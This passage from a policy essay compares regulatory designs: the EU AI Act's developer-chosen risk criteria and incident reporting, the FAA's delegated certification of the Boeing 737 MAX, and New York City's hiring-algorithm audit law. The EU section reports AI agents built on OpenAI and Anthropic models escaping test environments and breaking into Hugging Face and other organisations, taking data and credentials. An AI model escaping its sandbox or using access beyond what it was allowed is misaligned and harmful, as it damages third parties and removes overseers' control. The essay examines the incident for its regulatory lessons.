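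The two criteria also need different amounts of evidence. A test with 100 people in each group is enough to show that 40% is above 20%. But its margin of error on the two-point difference is about 14 points, so it cannot show that the added risk is below five points. A developer that took the safety margin seriously would need about 2,000 people per group.

Companies have used both approaches. Under its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is an added-risk test. OpenAI's April 2025 framework used capability thresholds, but allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Code leans toward an absolute test because it requires capability tiers for the four compulsory risks. But the developer decides how to use its tiers, and could argue that reaching one is acceptable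 because other companies' models already have.

### The case for letting developers write the standard

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described this kind of law in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The regulator requires each firm to study its own risks, write a plan for dealing with them and follow it, rather than telling firms what equipment to use or setting a limit on the harm they cause. American meat plants, for example, have to identify where contamination could get in and set controls at those points. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach worked best when firms differ too much for a single rule to suit them all and the regulator cannot easily measure the results.

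Frontier AI seems to fit that description. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much a model changes the odds of an epidemic. A limit written in 2024 around that year's tests would already be obsolete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists both setting criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk as unsolved problems. Marta Ziosi had earlier been a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code. If specialists have not agreed on a criterion, making developers publish and defend different ones may be a reasonable way to find a good one.

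Some evidence suggests the approach can work. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear compared factories in American states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories elsewhere. The plans appeared to cut toxic releases by around 30%, although the effect faded after about six years. But factories can measure what they release, so outsiders could tell whether the plans were working. When a plan is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, a bad one will probably have the same visible results as a good one for years.

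Words like "appropriate" still have to be interpreted. *Regulatory Conversations* (2002), by the legal scholar Julia Black, describes how officials and firms tend to do this through discussion. A firm proposes an interpretation, officials question it, the firm revises it, and other firms hear about the exchange. Over time, the industry comes to share an understanding of the rule that nobody could get from the text alone. If the AI Office compared several developers' tiers for biological risk and told the developer with the laxest tiers that it had fallen behind, the standard could rise without a new law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

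The conversation can also favor the industry. The Code defines "best practice" partly as whatever developers of these models accept among themselves. A weak method that they all use could therefore pass unless the regulator has enough knowledge and independence to object.

British bank supervision before the 2008 financial crisis shows what can happen when a regulator doesn't keep formal records of its discussions with firms. Britain's Financial Services Authority relied on broad principles and discussions with banks. In June 2007 it let Northern Rock use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed, and the bank then announced a higher dividend. By September, depositors were queuing to withdraw their money. The bank failed mainly because it could no longer borrow, so its failure is not clear evidence against letting firms model their own risks. But the regulator's internal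 review found that supervisors had not formally recorded key meetings with the bank, which made it hard to establish afterwards what they had discussed.

### The objection that the public should decide

The Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticized the delegation of these judgments in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They argued that the Act treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable and lets experts make much of that judgment, and that the experts' answer may not match what citizens would trust. They wrote before the Code existed and mostly about other parts of the Act, such as the technical standards for high-risk systems. Their objection seems even stronger here because a company is judging its own product. The company earns revenue if it accepts the risk, but an epidemic would also kill people who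 had never used the model.

It matters who makes a value judgment, even when evidence cannot determine the right answer. The NRC's commissioners could not derive their 0.1% limit from evidence either, but they were presidential appointees who answered to Congress and published the number as their own. The Code does not guarantee the public a role. It lists surveys and interviews with lay people among the methods developers can use to gather information, but a developer can choose other methods from the list.

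Elected politicians passed the Act and chose to delegate, but they voted for a duty to mitigate risk and never voted on how much risk could remain. A better defence of delegating is that politicians might have made a worse decision, or might never have reached one, as happened with the votes on GM crops.

Uncertainty is a much stronger reason for leaving some parts of the decision to developers than for leaving others. Developers are probably best placed to design the tests, and legislators would do it badly. But a legislature does not need to understand virology to decide whether a company may add to a danger because its competitors already have. That question, raised in the worked example, is about fairness and responsibility, and Parliament could have answered it in one sentence.

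### Whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported

Incident reports are supposed to show the regulator when a developer's judgment was wrong. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had turned off some safety filters for the test. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own.

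The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm, which DLA Piper (2025) lists while noting that many of the terms are vague. The break-in fits them unevenly:

- Nobody reported a death or serious harm to anyone's health.
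- The Act also covers "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and a platform for sharing models may not count as critical infrastructure.
- Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights count too. If the agents obtained Europeans' personal data, this might apply, but when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in it was still checking whether they had reached any customer or partner data.
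- The last kind is serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, which does not cover general-purpose models, considers how permanent the damage is, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). A company can replace stolen credentials, but it cannot recall copied data.

Under the Act's definition alone, OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not have to report the break-in. The Code weakens that argument because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", a phrase that describes the break-in well. But under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict, so a breach that causes none of the four harms may still not have to be reported.

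Another dispute, reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the Act applied at all. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official arguing that the Act starts to apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. The official's reading makes sense as policy, since a developer could otherwise keep quiet about the worst failures of a model it had not yet released. The text supports that reading less clearly, because OpenAI never meant to run a real-world test. Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risk during development as well, but the Code is voluntary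 and cannot widen the Act's scope.

Commission officials said that OpenAI informed them before making the incident public, as did Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during tests (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI learned of its models' role only after July 16, so it seems to have met even the Code's deadline. Legal commentators disagree about whether it had to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, think OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

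One case already supported their worry when they wrote. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. If the definition stays this unclear, which incidents the regulator hears about will depend partly on how each developer interprets it.

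Another provision of the Code, which may matter more, requires a signatory to update its Model Report if a serious incident or near miss gives it reason to think that its explanation of why the risks are acceptable no longer holds. OpenAI could therefore win the argument about the four harms and still have to reconsider its judgment that the risks are acceptable.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

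Since August 2, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office and the national authorities (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

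So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent the first formal requests on August 24. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

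In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details about the escaped agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission had just sent further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies had filed incident reports but that her staff had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company in that position cannot report an incident on time, however clear the definition is.

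In December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found a breach or fined anyone.

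### Whether the Commission could reject a criterion

Suppose a developer released the model in the worked example because it passed the added-risk test, but the AI Office thought the absolute level of risk was far too high. The Act has no procedure for vetoing a developer's criterion, but the Commission could probably get the same result in one of two ways.

The first is to find that the developer has not done its duty under Article 55 to mitigate systemic risk. Following the Code would not fully protect the developer, because the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could also argue that the developer had not followed the Code, because its criterion was not "appropriate". The developer would reply that the Code required it to choose a criterion, and that it had explained its choice in a document the AI Office had received.

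The other way is to act against the model. If the developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine a developer that refuses. These measures would leave the criterion formally unchanged but make it useless. Before going that far, the AI Office can negotiate with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding, so the most likely outcome is a revised criterion reached through the kind of conversation Black described.

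The Commission would have to give reasons that could survive in court. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed that EU governments had imposed against the advice of their own expert committee. The court held that political institutions decide how much risk society should tolerate, and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". That principle would also help the Commission overrule a company. But the law behind the antibiotic ban let the authorities decide from the start, whereas the AI Act lets the developer decide first and puts the burden of objecting on the Commission.

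The Commission would also be in an awkward position if it told a developer that a 40% risk was unacceptable, because it has not published the level it considers too high. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, which makes a confrontation even more politically difficult. A formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would be a natural time to state a limit, but the Commission could instead decide the case on late or missing incident reports, without addressing the criteria for acceptable risk.

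## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The EU's AI Act lets developers choose their own safety criteria. Under American aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the criteria for airliners, but employees of the manufacturer make many of the official findings that a plane meets them, an arrangement known as delegated certification. Flying has become extremely safe under it. But the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017, and two of the planes crashed within about two years, killing 346 people.

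### Who writes the criteria and who makes the findings

Airliners need a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane. The type certificate involves the hardest safety judgments. When a manufacturer applies for one, the FAA sets the list of regulations the design must meet. They then agree on how the manufacturer will show compliance with each regulation, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The FAA issues the certificate once someone has made an official finding on every regulation.

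The manufacturer's employees make many of the findings that an aircraft meets FAA requirements. At Boeing, these employees belong to a special unit and represent the FAA when they sign a finding. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and audits the unit's work. It does not delegate writing regulations, granting exemptions from them, or issuing the type certificate.

In 2019 the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of aircraft. The FAA initially delegated approval of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and later delegated more. The reviewers also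 described compliance as the result of a negotiation between Boeing and the FAA, without clear definitions of key terms such as "substantial". So Boeing had some influence over the criteria as well as the findings.

The sociologist John Downer explained in *Trust and Technology* (2010) why regulators accept such arrangements. Officials can't know a complex aircraft as well as the people who built it, so they judge whether the engineers are competent and honest instead. This spares the government from duplicating Boeing's expertise, but a regulator that misjudges the engineers may miss flaws in the plane.

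### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's criteria for aircraft systems are stricter for more dangerous failures. A "major" failure makes the crew's job noticeably harder, a "hazardous" one could kill or seriously injure a few people, and a "catastrophic" one could destroy the plane.

| Severity of failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Failure-free test hours needed to demonstrate it |
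|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from rough arithmetic. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours.

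The last column of the table assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, *r*, so the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours, a manufacturer needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%. That takes about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

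The FAA approved the largest MAX, the MAX 10, in October 2026 after "thousands of hours of test flights", according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). If those flights totalled 5,000 hours with no catastrophic failure, they would show only that such failures happen less often than about once every 1,700 hours, which a busy airliner flies in around seven months.

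Engineers therefore calculate the probability, much as they do for reactor accidents. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the failures may not be independent. In 1983, mechanics left the same small oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three lost oil on one flight. The probability of a software failure is even harder to calculate, because software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. It usually fails in situations its designers did not expect.

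### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Downer, in *Rational Accidents* (2023), argues that neither tests nor calculations can establish reliability this high. Every test depends on judgments about what matters in the real world, and its result is only as good as those judgments. To check that an engine can survive a bird strike, for example, engineers fire dead birds into it, and they have to choose how many, how heavy and how fast.

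Engineers can also be wrong even when they have good reasons for their beliefs. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), Downer examined an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost a large part of its roof in flight in 1988. Engineers had expected any tear in the aircraft's skin to stay small and release the cabin pressure safely, but many tiny cracks joined up. Downer thinks some accidents of this kind are unavoidable, because the people involved had no good reason to doubt what they believed.

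Yet airliners are about as reliable as the regulations demand. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly, fly them in huge numbers, and investigate failures. A new airliner resembles its predecessors closely enough that their record is good evidence of its reliability. The calculations look accurate because engineers are mostly describing a design they already know.

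The size of the fleet makes this plausible. Boeing has delivered between 11,000 and 12,000 737s, according to the safety specialist Peter Ladkin in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*. If 8,000 of them each fly 3,000 hours a year, they log 24 million hours a year. At that rate, checking the overall target of one system-related accident per 10 million hours would take about 15 months, but checking a single one-in-a-billion failure would take 125 years. Concorde, by contrast, was a radical design with a tiny fleet. It flew passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, until one crash in 2000 gave it a far worse accident rate than ordinary airliners.

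Downer cannot easily separate the effect of slow design change from that of other causes, such as better pilot training and air traffic control. But his argument explains why a regulator should be wary of applying aviation's numbers to a technology without aviation's history.

### Whether AI models meet these conditions

AI models accumulate hours of use much faster than aircraft. If 300 million people each use a model for ten minutes a day, their use totals 3 billion hours in two months. A developer could therefore measure quite rare failures, provided that users notice and report them. This might work for errors such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine, but it works badly for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist who got useful help would not report it. Attackers also look for weak points, so billions of hours of innocent use are poor evidence of how well a model's safeguards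 will resist them.

The condition about small design changes is much harder to meet. A Boeing engineer can usually point to the parts that differ between two aircraft, but a developer that trains a new model gets billions of new numbers and has to test which behaviors carried over. Abilities can also change a lot, as when the best score on METR's software tasks roughly doubled in the spring of 2026.

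Successive models share much of their architecture and training, so a minor update may deserve some credit for its predecessor's record. But there is no accepted way to tell when two models are similar enough to justify that credit. Aviation has rules for making this decision about aircraft, and the MAX shows how those rules can go wrong.

### How MCAS got through certification

The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative of that plane. Boeing therefore applied to amend the old type certificate. For an amendment, the FAA reviews what has changed and what the change affects, and does not have to review the rest again. The international reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure.

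The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The sensors were the same as on the previous model, and MCAS did not affect them, so the procedure for amendments didn't prompt anyone to ask how a faulty sensor would affect the new software.

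According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major" in ordinary flight and "hazardous" in extreme maneuvers. To meet the one-in-10-million limit for the hazardous case, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the plane would be in that part of its flight range. This allowed the failure itself to happen as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not a standard input to this calculation.

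The ratings mattered because FAA guidance prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If Boeing had rated a false activation "catastrophic", it could not have relied on one sensor.

The lower ratings depended on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognize the problem and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees before the pilot stopped it. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The reviewers found no studies to support using that guidance for airline pilots, and a NASA experiment had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the problem.

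Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. It had designed the software for high speeds, but flight tests showed that the plane also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved an extended version that could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. If a pilot took ten seconds to react, the software would now move it the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not update its safety assessment. It also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would correct each one before the next.

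### What Boeing told the FAA

The House of Representatives investigated the MAX for 18 months. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasizing that it was new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed with the plan.

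Some of these representatives noticed the right problems. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activations. Four knew that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA about the test, although no rule required Boeing to disclose it. The test was a good reason to question the four-second assumption, although one slow response doesn't show how often airline pilots would be slow.

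The FAA also lacked information when it agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. Boeing requested the removal hours after the managers approved the stronger MCAS, but the FAA officials who agreed to it did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is harsher than the reviewers', but the two accounts agree on most of the important facts. The reviewers found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that Boeing had scattered the details across documents that went to different offices. Boeing said it had "learned many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

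In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

Pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the FAA may partly explain why they did not tell the agency more. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded reported "undue pressure". The representatives also had to try to resolve a concern inside Boeing before taking it to the FAA. Delegation had put people with the right expertise close to the problem, but most of what they knew stayed inside the company.

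### The crashes and the grounding

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The same thing had happened to the same plane the day before, but a third pilot in the cockpit had told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely.

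Nine days after the crash, the FAA told pilots to use that procedure. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board, after another false sensor reading triggered MCAS. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew did cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, but they apparently could not turn the manual trim wheel at the speed the plane was flying.

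Mistakes on the ground contributed to the Lion Air crash, and a crew had survived the same fault on a flight the day before. Some commentators blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots, but certification is supposed to allow for ordinary pilots and ordinary repairs. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues that Boeing had to fix.

China grounded the MAX on March 11, and Indonesia followed the same day. Britain and the EU acted on March 12, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the plane on March 13, and the FAA did so a few hours later. Foreign regulators normally rely heavily on the FAA's findings about American aircraft, so their decision to act before it did showed a serious loss of trust. The FAA cleared a redesigned MAX in November 2020. The Canadian and European authorities did their own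 reviews and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until 2023.

### What changed afterwards

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but limited it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and a manufacturer can face penalties for interfering with them. Before the agency delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

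The law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. The MAX 10 lacked one and was not ready in time. Congress exempted it in return for other safety improvements.

Separately, the FAA took back the job of issuing the airworthiness certificate for each finished plane, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, according to the FAA (2026). The Transportation Department's inspector general criticized a 2023 attempt to restore Boeing's authority, finding that officials had used no objective criteria, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts that should have held the panel in place.

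From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings", and that Boeing regained full authority to issue the certificates on July 20, 2026. This was a sensible way to test delegation, because both groups inspected planes from the same factories. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing results. The trial also checked only whether each plane matched its approved design, and the MCAS planes that crashed had matched theirs.

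### What the safety record can show

Defenders of delegation can point out that commercial flying is very safe. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. That run ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but the collision had no obvious connection with certification. The reviewers noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and thought delegation was not unsafe in itself if the regulator stayed properly involved. They believed more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

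This record is good evidence that flying can be very safe with delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation helps, because regulators certified no comparable group of airliners without it. It also comes mostly from older designs, so it could not show that a new function like MCAS was safe. The MAX fleet was making about 8,600 flights a week when regulators grounded it. Even if it had flown that often since entering service in May 2017, its two crashes would mean a crash rate at least six times the worldwide average.

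In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer called the Alaska Airlines failure "an anomaly with ominous implications", because simple manufacturing errors rarely endanger modern airliners. One incident can't show that Boeing's standards had slipped in general, but if they had, accident statistics would be slow to reveal it. At the 2019 average accident rate, an aircraft type that makes a million flights a year has a fatal crash every two and a half to three years. If its manufacturer became careless enough to double that rate, it could take years to distinguish the change from bad luck.

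## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside auditor to check hiring software for bias, but sets no criteria for the software to meet. Oversight of the 737 MAX was nearly the opposite, because Boeing's own employees judged whether the plane met criteria that the FAA had written. The city enacted the law in 2021 and was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

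Employers use hiring algorithms to read résumés, score tests and analyze video interviews. The journalist Hilke Schellmann has described a tool that marked applicants down if their résumés contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software does this when the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is exempt. Two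 employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

A covered employer must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the software, at least ten business days beforehand according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*. In the same notice, it must tell them that they can request another selection process. But Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the employer need not provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The penalty is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The law does not let job seekers sue over a missing audit.

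### The impact ratio

The auditor compares how the software treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the software picks candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that was picked, called the selection rate. If the software scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

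*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The table adds three invented cases.

| What is counted | Men (of 100) | Women (of 100) | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced by the software | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
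| Advanced by less even-handed software | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Scored in the top 10%, same scores | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

Federal agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other limit. An employer whose software produced the second row would comply by publishing the 0.20 and could go on using the software. The employer might well be breaking discrimination law, but a federal agency or a rejected applicant would have to pursue the violation.

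The last two rows show a problem with how the law measures scoring tools. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would interview three times as many men as women. But it would publish a perfect impact ratio of 1.00, because the law compares the shares of men and women who score above the median.

Missing data can also change the result. Suppose that in the first row another 20 people applied without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their ratio would be 0.67. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.00. Either way, the auditor would report 0.80, because the law leaves these people out of the calculation and only requires the audit to state their number.

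### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and gave employers a chance to correct them. The final count was 18 audits and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time.

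These numbers don't prove that any particular employer broke the law, though they look like widespread noncompliance. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also be hiding an audit, or have posted one that the students missed. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that should and don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

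One employer said that, to comply with the law, it did not use hiring software for jobs in New York, though it did elsewhere. That changed how it hired, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software were fairer.

The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Lawyers might reasonably advise an employer not to post a bad ratio, because anyone suing it for discrimination could use the ratio as evidence, and losing such a suit could cost far more than the city's fines.

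Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom were at the American Civil Liberties Union, later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This need not contradict the earlier study, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The audits show that at least some employers publish unflattering numbers, though some of the low ratios may be due to chance. If unbiased software advances half of all applicants, and two groups have 20 applicants each, one group's ratio will fall below 0.8 nearly half the time.

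The quality of the audits was a bigger problem than the ratios. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Employers can pool their data with other users of the same software, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The law also allows "test data" when there isn't enough real data. One auditor used a random number generator to invent the applicants' scores, so the audit could not detect bias in the software.

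### The comptroller checks the regulator

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement during the law's first two years and called it "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

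DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Researchers had already identified all 32 as having published an audit, so the review could not have caught an employer that simply ignored the law.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. DCWP refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But job seekers can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells the audits the law requires and would benefit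 from stricter enforcement, though they also report DCWP's side.

DCWP became a stronger agency in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The additional staff could easily catch invented data and missing summaries. They would find it harder to check an employer's claim that its software is only one factor among several, because they would have to find out how its managers actually make decisions.

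Other legislatures have chosen different rules. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has since January 2026 prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it requires notice. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audits.

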